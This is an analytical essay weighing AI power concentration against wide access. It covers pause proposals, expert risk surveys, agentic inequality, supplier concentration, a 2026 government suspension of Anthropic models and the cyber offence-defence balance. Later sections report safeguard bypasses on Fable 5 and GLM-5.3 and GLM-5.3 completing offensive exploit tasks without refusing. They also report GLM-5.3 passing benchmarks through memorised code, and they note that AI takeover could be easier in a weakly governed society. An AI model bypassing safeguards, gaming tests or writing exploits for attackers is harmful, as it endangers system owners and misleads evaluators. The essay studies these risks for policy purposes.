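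The race to superintelligence could cause a catastrophe even if a single ruler would be safe. Aguirre thinks the race can end in four ways: an agreement or an outside force stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the rivals destroy each other's ability to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. Supporters of concentration need one side to win cleanly, but a nuclear-armed country that saw a rival close to winning would have strong reasons to sabotage or attack it.

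Aguirre doesn't think wide access is the answer, because he believes that if very capable and autonomous AI spread widely, it would be nearly impossible to stop some of it from making itself more powerful. He thinks the owners of a more centralised system could still hold it back, provided they didn't feel forced to race.

### Limits on the strongest systems

MIRI wants a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence until developers can align it. As a start, governments would build an "off switch". They would find out who is developing advanced AI, track the necessary hardware and restrict the work to a few monitored sites, so that they could shut it down if they decided to. The same arrangements could help with smaller emergencies, such as AI systems that flood the internet with traffic.

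Aguirre would put hard caps on the computing power that anyone can use to train or run an AI system. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm done by systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, and apply looser rules to AI that lacks at least one of these traits. A narrow system that is superhuman at designing medicines could qualify for the looser rules, as could a general assistant that works under close human supervision. He calls this kind of AI Tool AI and wants people to use it widely. He agrees with many supporters of concentration that ordinary people should have capable AI, but he wouldn't let a ruler have stronger systems.

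Whoever enforced a ban would have some power, but much less than the owner of an obedient superintelligence. Aguirre describes chips that would run only with permission from several authorities, so that no government could decide alone. Whether such restrictions would work, and what their downsides would be, are separate questions.

He concedes that major powers have rarely been prevented from developing a technology they badly wanted, but they have sometimes chosen to stop. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals after learning that even an unanswered attack would be disastrous for the attacker. Leaders who accepted MIRI's estimate would have a similar reason to stop, since winning the race would kill them too. Leaders who thought the risk was 5% might keep going.

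### Comparing a bad ruler with many users

Suppose developers do solve alignment, and the choice is between one ruler and many independent users. The chance of a lasting disaster under each arrangement is the chance that it goes badly multiplied by the chance that no one could put things right afterwards. The figures below are illustrative and cover the same period for both.

| Arrangement | Chance of disaster | Chance that nobody can undo it | Chance of lasting disaster |
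|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler, hopeful view | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| One ruler, fearful view | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Many users, hopeful view | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Many users, fearful view | 80% | 50% | 40% |

Someone who is hopeful about rulers and fearful about users will prefer concentration by a wide margin, and someone with the opposite views will prefer wide access by an even wider one. For someone hopeful about both or fearful about both, the two options are close enough that a small change in the guesses could reverse the preference.

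Most of the danger from a ruler comes at the beginning, when somebody gains control and turns out to be good or bad, whereas wide access carries a risk every year, as in the earlier model of expected attacks. A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 5% over fifty years. Wide access would therefore need defences that keep the risk below about 0.1% a year to be safer over that period than a ruler with a 5% chance of being monstrous. If that chance were 50%, wide access could carry a risk of about 1.4% a year and still be no more dangerous than the ruler.

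It is harder than it looks to judge which catastrophes are reversible. If AI made a tyrant's rule permanent, his subjects could hope only for a change of heart. Supporters of concentration think that likely, and critics don't. A plague released by one user could kill millions, but civilisation could still recover and improve its defences. A plague that killed everyone would be worse than most tyrannies, because even a cruel ruler's subjects may one day live better. The table also leaves out recoverable disasters, although a disaster that killed a hundred million people would be a strong reason to avoid an arrangement that made it likely.

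Each arrangement can also turn into the other. If one of many users wins a war against the rest, the winner becomes the sole ruler, and probably an unusually ruthless one. An attempt to install a single ruler can start a war between several contenders. The table leaves out both risks, so the hopeful row for each arrangement looks better than it should.

A pause is easier to reverse than either spreading the strongest AI widely or keeping it in few hands, since people who regret a pause can start building again. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and a ruler with unlimited power is unlikely to give it up. This is a strong argument for waiting while the probabilities are so uncertain. It is weaker if a country could secretly break the agreement and win, or if the delay led to many deaths that advanced AI would have prevented. Aguirre expects Tool AI to provide much of that benefit.

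### What 272 experts estimated

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic.

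They did this for two versions of the following five years, one in which companies and governments carried on as before and one in which they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe as things stand (95% interval) | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |

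The intervals overlap heavily, so the study gives little reason to rank one risk above the other. When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, the order reversed: 23.5% chose power centralisation and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%.

These categories don't match the choice between a ruler and many users. Dangerous capabilities include harm from malicious people, but also misaligned AI and ordinary failures, which a company could still suffer if it kept its AI to itself. Power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of benefits as well as control by a few. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be equally bad. A $100 billion loss would be far below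 Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation, and the world would recover from it.

The experts may also have been too worried. The 120 who said they knew about dangerous capabilities and the 80 who said they knew about power centralisation may have chosen those subjects because they were already concerned about them. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a good track record. The estimates also cover only the five years to 2030, not the centuries over which a ruler might improve or a defence might fail.

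Even accurate estimates would not show which arrangement is safer, because the experts rated both risks in the same expected world. They didn't estimate how much wide access would raise one risk or lower the other. The scenario with practical efforts doesn't help, since each expert had to imagine the policies, and restricting access to reduce misuse could concentrate power further. To compare the arrangements, researchers would have to ask the same people to estimate the chance of lasting disaster under wide access, control by a few and a pause.

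## Does wide use of AI really spread power?

Wide access to AI can protect people from a takeover only if it makes them stronger relative to whoever might dominate them. An AI agent can give someone new abilities without doing that. For example, a candle maker with an agent can now run a shop without staff. But if every other candle maker has the same agent, he has no advantage over any of them, and the company that supplies the agents may have gained more than all of them.

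### More ability without more influence

Absolute power is what a person can do, while relative power is how far they can get their way when somebody else wants something different. Suppose customers divide their spending among sellers in proportion to how much marketing each does. The candle maker does one unit of marketing and a large chain does 99, so he gets 1% of sales. The table shows how his share changes when both start using agents.

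| Candle maker's marketing | Chain's marketing | His share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 10 times as much | 1% |
| 10 times as much | Twice as much | 4.8% |
| Twice as much | 10 times as much | 0.2% |

In the last row he does twice as much as before and loses four-fifths of his share.

Many absolute gains from AI are worth having whatever anyone else gets, and some also shift relative power. For example, a tenant whose AI agent can spot an illegal fee in a lease doesn't need an agent as good as the landlord's lawyer, because the landlord was relying on the tenant not to understand the lease. Absolute gains are less likely to shift power when both sides keep improving and the better one wins.

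### Better agents, and more of them

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish three gaps between users: whether they have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. They think the third makes agents unlike earlier technology, because running many at once is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool. A chain with a thousand agents could write to every gift shop in the country while the candle maker's agent was still writing to the shops in his town. But extra agents add less when they are all alike, and several cheap but varied ones can outperform a single better one, so the advantage money buys is not always proportional to the amount spent.

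Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when some people have a weaker AI model acting for them than others do. In December 2025, the company gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had its Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. Nobody could step in once the bargaining began. The researchers ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone had Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

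Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku agents did, and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so the stronger agent gave its user an average advantage of 12 or 13% per deal. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference.

The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus run and 11 their Haiku run, a split that chance could easily produce. These were volunteers from one company trading things they could do without, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for rents or wages. The lack of complaints is more worrying than the prices,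 because people who can't tell that a weak agent is costing them money have no reason to look for a better one.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites several other early studies in which the weaker agent tends to lose. One proposed remedy is to give everyone a decent basic agent. Another is a credential that lets an agent deal only with others of similar ability, but this would be hard to use against a landlord or an employer because people often can't choose whom they deal with.

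### A few companies supply most businesses

Three companies account for about 88% of American businesses' use of language models in their own software, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). Its author, Hrant Kostanyan, works for Reflection, an AI company that signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open-weight models. The figure comes from Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. They surveyed 495 American decision-makers in November 2025, asked what share of their AI work went to each model, and weighted the answers by the scale of each business. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which had the largest share.

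Two other counts help to check the figure. One is in Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025), and the other is from Langfuse (2025), which records how the applications of more than 20,000 organisations use AI.

| Source | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | 25% | 32% | 20% | 77% |
| Langfuse, September 2025 | 55.3% | 7.3% | 13.1% | 75.7% |
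| Tully and colleagues, November 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% | 88% |

Different companies lead in different samples, but the same three companies have at least three-quarters of the market in each. The counts are about a year old. Open-weight models had only 11% of the market in the November survey, but by August 2026 they handled more than half of the traffic at Vercel, whose customers are developers rather than large firms.

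A small number of suppliers can set prices and terms for everyone who builds on their models, but they can also lose customers quickly. According to Menlo, OpenAI had half of the business market in 2023 and about a quarter two years later. Start-ups have done well selling workplace applications built on AI models, earning 63% of the revenue from them in 2025, up from 36% a year earlier. That spreads income among more firms, but a start-up that depends on one of the three suppliers has no more right to the supplier's model than any other customer.

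### The June 2026 suspension

Suppliers can withdraw access to AI, and governments can make them. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its strongest model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts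 Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7, from one of the open-weight families. Anthropic ran these tests itself and Fable is its own product, so the results are not neutral evidence on whether the order was justified.

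The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, calling them "certain trusted partners" in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted by Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had been working to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but stopped more harmless requests, and it promised the government earlier access to future models. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

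The practical damage was probably small, because both models were three days old and Anthropic's other models kept working. A business that had relied on Fable for years would have lost far more. Sharp and colleagues point out that people with the fewest alternatives are likely to depend most on their agents.

The episode is stronger evidence about who holds power over whom. Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it within hours, so a supplier's goodwill doesn't guarantee its customers access. For five days, some American organisations had a model that nobody abroad could use. A government planning a power grab could deliberately cut off its opponents in the same way.

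In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) expects that a few AI firms could one day hold a similar power, mounting the equivalent of a national strike against a country by withholding access, or ruining a business they disliked. Their power depends on how hard the leading models are to copy. A country with its own open-weight model a few months behind the leading ones would suffer, but could carry on.

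### Bargaining when nobody needs your work

Having an AI assistant does little to help someone whose power came from others needing her work. Suppose an accountant earns $80,000 a year and AI learns to do her job for $5,000. Her employer no longer has a reason to pay her more than $5,000. With AI, she might do the work of ten accountants, but her employer can buy that much work for $50,000, which is also what she would spend to run her own agents. Even if she can do ten times as much as before, her employer could get the same work from AI for the same price if she refused to do it.

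Carvalho thinks the political consequences could be severe. He argues that advanced economies built welfare states to head off socialist revolutions, and that elites with AI and robots to work and fight for them would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and none to pay for a basic income. He compares most people to the samurai after Japan's Meiji Restoration of 1868, who were as skilled with swords as ever but no match for conscripts with modern rifles. Because the samurai were themselves an elite, the comparison could also support the hope that cheap technology will defeat elites, although the conscripts were fighting for a government that commanded them.

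Carvalho describes his scenario as a tail risk. It requires robots as well as software, and it assumes that elites care little about anyone they don't depend on. But the accountant's problem arises without either condition, as soon as AI can do one person's job more cheaply. If that becomes true of nearly everyone, the result is gradual disempowerment.

### Who has gained so far

Some of the best evidence that wide use of AI spreads power concerns small firms. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compares areas with high and low levels of AI before and after the release of ChatGPT. The high-AI areas each gained about five extra new firms per quarter. They gained about eight extra small firms, while fewer large firms started up. The paper's explanation is that AI takes the place of managers whom a small founder couldn't afford. However, the number of new firms only measures entry into a market, and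 many of these firms may earn little or soon close.

Start-ups built around AI also seem to need fewer people. Kim and Koning (2026) find in *AI-Native Firms* that these start-ups have flatter hierarchies than other start-ups but similar valuations, so each employee accounts for more of the value. That helps a few founders challenge a large company, but it also means that fewer staff share in the success of a challenger that wins.

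Skill matters at least as much as size. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) describes a field experiment in which Otis and colleagues tested an AI business assistant with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. The assistant raised revenue and profit by more than 15% for entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing better than the median, but lowered them by nearly 10% for the rest. This widened the gap between the two groups. The assistant seems to have offered both groups plenty of ideas. The stronger entrepreneurs tended to pick the ones that suited their business, while the weaker ones more often cut prices or bought advertising, even where that was bad advice.

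Sharp and colleagues, however, cite studies in which AI helped less experienced staff most. People in those studies used AI in jobs where the employer had already decided what needed doing. Entrepreneurs and people who direct agents have to choose the goal themselves, so the Kenyan result is the better guide to wide access. Agents that explain their reasoning might narrow the gap by teaching people to judge advice.

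Firms that start early may also be hard to catch. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, trace productivity gains from AI to what they call organization capital, the durable knowledge that a firm builds up by learning how to work with AI. A latecomer that buys the same model still has to build up that knowledge.

The gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South is growing slowly. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that 24.7% of working-age people in the North and 14.1% in the South used AI in the second half of 2025. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) puts the figures at 27.5% and 15.4% for the first quarter of 2026. The gap rose from 10.6 to 12.1 percentage points, but people in the North were about 1.8 times as likely to use AI in both periods.

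The same report has a better example of why use is a poor measure of power. The United Arab Emirates leads the world, with 70.1% of working-age people using AI, and the United States is 21st with 31.3%. Yet the US government switched off Fable 5 in the Emirates with a letter, and the Emirates has no comparable power over models made in California.

### How users can push back

OpenAI's loss of market share suggests that customers do leave suppliers. Users also influence what companies build. Tully and colleagues estimate that 27% of business spending on AI applications begins with individual users rather than management, compared with 7% for ordinary software. Cursor, a programming tool, reached $200 million in revenue before it hired anyone to sell to large companies, because programmers adopted it themselves and then brought it to work. Cursor let them switch to a new model as soon as one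 came out, which made them less dependent on any single supplier.

Users have the most influence over an AI supplier when many of them want the same thing and the supplier wants their money. They would have much less influence over a company that earned most of its income by using its own AI, or one acting under government orders.

Agents could also weaken online platforms' control over what people see and buy. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* describes this as one of their most promising effects. A shopper's agent could compare every seller, point out a misleading discount and negotiate a price, so a marketplace would gain less from putting its own products first. But an agent is only useful if it can reach the services it needs, and cloud companies, banks and marketplaces can each block agents or charge them for access. A law requiring these companies to admit customers'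 agents might help users more than a more capable model would.

Downloadable models protect people best against being cut off. Kostanyan compares a closed model to something people rent and an open-weight one to something they own. The June order didn't affect anyone who was running Kimi on their own machines, and no later order could have deleted their copies. But owning the weights removes only one form of dependence. Sharp and colleagues note that computing power, engineers and expertise then become the limits, and that all of these favour people with money. Someone who rents a server to run such a model still depends on a provider, though they can choose which one. The downloaded model also stays the same, and users get a better one only if somebody with a great deal of computing power chooses to release it.

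Open-weight models therefore give people a minimum level of capability. That could be enough for a newspaper to keep publishing or a court to check a government's claims, but it wouldn't be enough to resist an opponent with far stronger AI.

### How both dangers could arrive together

Wide use of AI could increase both mass harm and concentrated power, though people often assume that more of one means less of the other. Resisting domination takes power relative to those who would dominate, while killing a large number of people mostly takes absolute power, unless somebody is able to prevent it. Suppose AI makes an ordinary person ten times as capable and a large company a thousand times as capable. The company's advantage over the person has grown a hundredfold, but the person may now be able to make a weapon they couldn't make before.

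Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, examines how such dangers could worsen each other. A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more harm together than they would separately. Bales begins with a fairly reassuring world in which no one actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI seeks unlimited resources. He then argues that several harms from AI, including wider access to weapons and greater inequality, could each weaken society's ability to deal with the others.

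Inequality could make weapons harder to control. Bales draws on historical work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson to describe how people who can't get into the elite may try to overthrow it, with support from others who feel left behind. This unrest weakens the state that is supposed to stop attacks. Weapons could in turn make inequality harder to reduce, because preventing attacks and recovering from them use up money and attention. Covid had a similar effect on the British health service, leaving it with little capacity to spare at the pandemic's peak. Wealthy people who can pay for private hospitals and guarded homes may feel little urgency about either problem.

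In the earlier model of expected attacks, resentment and a weaker state could together add more risk than the sum of their separate effects, because the factors multiply. With strong defences, the expected number of successful attacks was 0.01. That number doubles to 0.02 if resentment doubles the share of people willing to attack, or if a weaker state lets through twice as many attempts. If both happen, it rises to 0.04.

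The part of this argument about rich people is weaker than the rest. A gated community protects them much better from a riot than from an infectious disease, so they have selfish reasons to pay for defences against the worst weapons even if they ignore inequality. Bales also deliberately leaves out AI's benefits, including better cyber defence and more capable governments, and he acknowledges that one harm can reduce another, as when a dramatic accident leads to stricter rules. He aims only to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, and he doesn't estimate how likely it is, so the paper can't settle whether wide access makes the world safer on balance.

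A world with many AI users may not be safe from tyranny. Bales suggests that a period of weak government could end in a coup, whose leaders then build a very strong government and use automated armies and surveillance to stay in power. People who had lived through several attacks might welcome this. He adds that an AI takeover would be easier in a weakly governed society, since officials and companies might already have handed most decisions to AI, and a divided public would be slow to agree that anything was wrong.

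## Do attackers or defenders gain more from shared tools?

In the earlier model of expected attacks, defences that stop 99% of attempts cut the expected number of successes from 1 to 0.01. AI could make those defences stronger or weaker. If AI helped attackers enough to lower that share to 90%, ten times as many attempts would succeed, even if no more people wanted to do harm.

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with preventing or limiting an attack when both sides use the available technology. It is hard to quantify. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that it can refer to what each side spends, the damage attackers do, or the influence they gain by threatening that damage. Estimates of what a cyberattack costs to mount differ by a factor of a million. Lohn therefore asks which way AI would shift the balance, without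 trying to decide who is ahead now.

### When both sides invest more

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more in a conflict, whereas people often talk as if a technology simply favours one or the other. They use contest success functions, which are formulas that turn the two sides' investments into the attacker's chance of success. In one of the simplest, that chance is A ÷ (A + D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's, so doubling both leaves the chance unchanged.

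"How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" models ground invasions and attacks on software. In both models, growth in investment favours the attacker when both sides invest little and the defender when both invest a lot. The paper calls this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

On land, equal increases in both sides' armies can help the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose a border has ten mountain passes, each wide enough for five units at a time. With no armies, nobody can invade. If each side has ten units, the defender can post one in every pass, and the attacker can send five against that one unit. If each side has a hundred, the defender can post ten in every pass, but the attacker can still send only five through at once.

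Garfinkel and Dafoe think this could help explain the effects of AI that mainly scales up existing capabilities. An AI that searches code for security flaws is one example, because it works much as if attackers and defenders had both hired thousands of extra people to look.

### A program with 100 flaws

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share x of them. Defenders fix every flaw they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws they found and the defenders missed, which is a share x(1 − x) of the total.

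| Share each side finds | Flaws only the attackers know | Chance that they have at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

The number of flaws that only attackers know rises to 25 and then falls. An attacker who searches harder at first mostly finds flaws that defenders have missed, but later mostly finds ones they have already fixed.

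The last column is less comforting, because an attacker may need only one flaw. When each side finds 90% of the flaws, attackers almost certainly still have one they can use, and defenders must find about 99.9% to reduce that chance to 10%. But well-protected systems have several layers. If an attacker needs a flaw in each of three independent programs and has a 63% chance of having each one, the chance of getting through all three is about 25%.

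The calculation is also based on the two sides searching independently, which they may not do if they share a tool. If everyone runs the same open-weight model on the same code, they will tend to find the same flaws. If both sides find exactly the same half, attackers have no flaws to themselves, rather than 25. If only attackers have the tool, and they find half the flaws while defenders find a tenth, attackers have 45 to themselves.

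This is one of the better arguments for wide access, but it applies only if defenders run the tool on their own software before an attacker exploits the flaws it finds.

### Slow patching

The model's most important omission is the delay between finding a flaw and fixing it. A software company may write a patch (a correction to the program) within days, but every hospital, school and factory that uses the program then has to install the patch, and some never do. Attackers also learn from the patch that the older version has a flaw.

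Suppose defenders have fixed a share p of the flaws they know about by the time an attacker arrives. Attackers can then use a share x(1 − px) of all flaws, which gives the following numbers out of 100.

| Share each side finds | Defenders fix all they find | They fix 90% | They fix half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 17.1 | 49.5 |

More searching by both sides helps attackers at first, but eventually helps defenders if they patch quickly. The turning point comes when x, the share of flaws each side has found, reaches 1/(2p), where p is the share of their finds that defenders fix. If p is a half or less, more searching helps attackers until both sides have found everything.

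Whether AI favours defence in software may therefore depend more on administrators than on AI researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model capable of hacking. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) expected attackers to exploit known but unpatched flaws more over the following months. An article in Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has such a model, and put more effort into securing their own and private companies' systems.

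The model also leaves out other things. Software companies keep adding features, and each release brings new flaws that nobody has looked for, so x never stays high for long. Flaws also vary in severity, from trivial ones to ones that let an intruder take over a whole network. Many attackers don't need a flaw, because they can trick an employee into giving them a password. But defenders can also catch an intruder after the break-in, or restore their files from a backup.

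### Has the balance changed before?

Some people think that those who predict a large shift in either direction ignore history. Computing power is about ten million times cheaper than it was in the 1970s, so criminals now have better computers than governments had then. Yet hackers are still active and have not brought down the internet. The share of people killed in war has risen and fallen since 1400 with no clear long-run trend, even though armies went from pikes to missiles. One possible explanation is that every attacker also has something to defend. An invader must hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attacks easier also makes attackers easier to attack.

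Critics reply that deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defense. Politics, medicine and the size of armies also affect them, and leaders who know that attacking has become harder may stop attacking. Individual weapons have clearly shifted the balance. Cannon made castles much less useful, and machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders in the First World War until tanks gave attackers a way through.

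The explanation also fits states much better than it fits the people who worry opponents of wide access. A government that starts a war could lose its cities, while the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual may have nothing they want to keep. Terrorists with homemade bombs have long been able to force much richer opponents to spend heavily on protection, without having to defend a country of their own.

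The history is still a reason to doubt that AI will make ordinary cybercrime overwhelming, because companies with money at stake have kept adapting. We can learn much less from it about rare attackers who want to cause as much damage as they can.

### Why cyber security might favour defence

Barak's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* argues that AI will help defenders of software more than attackers. He says software is insecure now partly because a company earns money from new features, while a flaw costs it nothing until somebody exploits it, and even then its customers often bear the cost. Security also takes programmers with special skills, and small organisations can't afford staff to install patches and watch their networks day and night.

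AI could change each of these. If writing code becomes almost free, companies no longer have to choose between fixing flaws and adding features. A small charity could have an AI agent that installs patches and looks for intruders around the clock. In the model's terms, AI would raise p as well as x. Barak also hopes that AI will make it practical to formally verify large programs, which means proving mathematically that they do what their specifications require. Such proofs remove whole classes of flaws without anyone having to find each one.

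Barak's example of what is possible is TeX, Donald Knuth's typesetting program. Knuth stopped adding features in 1990 and has only fixed errors since, and the program now has almost none. Few companies could do the same, because their customers want new features. Barak's argument depends on AI being good enough to let companies add features and still keep their software nearly free of errors.

Barak accepts that attackers may adopt AI sooner and so gain in the short run. Intruders can also trick AI agents, so a charity that gives an agent control of its network gives them a new target. Barak expects this weakness to shrink, and thinks people and AI would be safer together than either alone because they would make different mistakes. He concludes that cyber policy should put at least as much effort into getting AI to defenders as into keeping it from attackers.

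Lohn is less sure which side gains more. He collects nine arguments for each side, some of which conflict. Attackers need only one success, can choose whom to strike and when, and have less bureaucracy to deal with than defenders, who must also keep their services running. But attackers have to get past every defence, and defenders design their own networks and can watch what happens inside them. After considering how AI might affect each argument, Lohn finds no single answer for the whole field.

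His distinction between types of defender may matter most. A large bank has skilled staff working around the clock, but a small water company may have none. The same AI could make the bank safer and the water company easier to attack, at least until the water company gets a defender's agent too.

### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), is the best test so far of what happens when a strong hacking tool becomes public. Z.ai trained it to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 the company said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls and gave the model to selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released all 320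 billion parameters under a permissive licence.

In September, researchers at Anthropic published their own tests comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to trusted defenders under its Project Glasswing (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The main test was ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon University's set of 41 real flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. Working on isolated machines, each model receives a known flaw and tries to write a complete exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to take control of the target.

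GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. The two models also had similar success rates on an internal Anthropic test of 100 harder tasks, with 4% for GLM-5.3 and 6% for Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, succeeded on none of these tasks.

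A model may do well on a benchmark of known flaws because it saw the answers in training, and it may not be able to find new flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that when the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful flaw-finding runs that the firm examined.

Anthropic's other experiments are more convincing on this point because they included flaws that nobody had reported. In one, GLM-5.3 worked for about a day with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, found several unknown flaws in a browser component and combined them into a working exploit. The researchers reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers. In another, a smaller version of the model took eight hours to build an exploit from two flaws that were already public. The work required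 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40.

The cheaper experiment may be the more worrying one, because many computer owners take weeks to install the two fixes that would make the public flaws useless to an attacker. If an exploit costs $20 and takes a working day to build, a criminal can take advantage of that delay far more often than when the job needed a specialist. GLM-5.3's own safeguards were little obstacle, because simple methods got past them at least 64% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests.

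### How far behind the best closed models is it?

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, before Anthropic's. Kumari reports that CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and put it about four months behind the leading American models across several cyber benchmarks. Some of those American models were available only to vetted users. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months on an index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

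Several months make a large difference here. Mythos Preview was four months old when Z.ai announced its model, and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 is much stronger. Z.ai's own figures show the gap, though nobody had independently checked them when Baptista and Chen reported them.

| Z.ai's test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into exploits (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
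| Exploit tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Exploit tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

Z.ai's 54.4% is compatible with Anthropic's 12%. ExploitBench awards points for steps toward an exploit, so a model can score well without finishing one. Z.ai's figure is probably a score that includes these partial points.

If the figures are right, the open-weight model has caught up at finding flaws but not at exploiting them, which would be fairly good for defenders. They need to find flaws to fix them, whereas an attacker can do little with a flaw until somebody writes an exploit. But defenders also write exploits to show that a flaw is serious, so the skill isn't useful only to attackers.

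Irregular's tests also found a wide gap between the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multistage attacks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment that wasn't identical, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GLM-5.3 didn't refuse any of the offensive tasks.

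The speed of improvement matters more than the exact gap. CAISI (2026) judged the cyber skills of GLM-5.3's predecessor, released in June 2026, to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Neither model succeeded once on Anthropic's 100 harder tasks. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

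### The weaker result for Kimi K3

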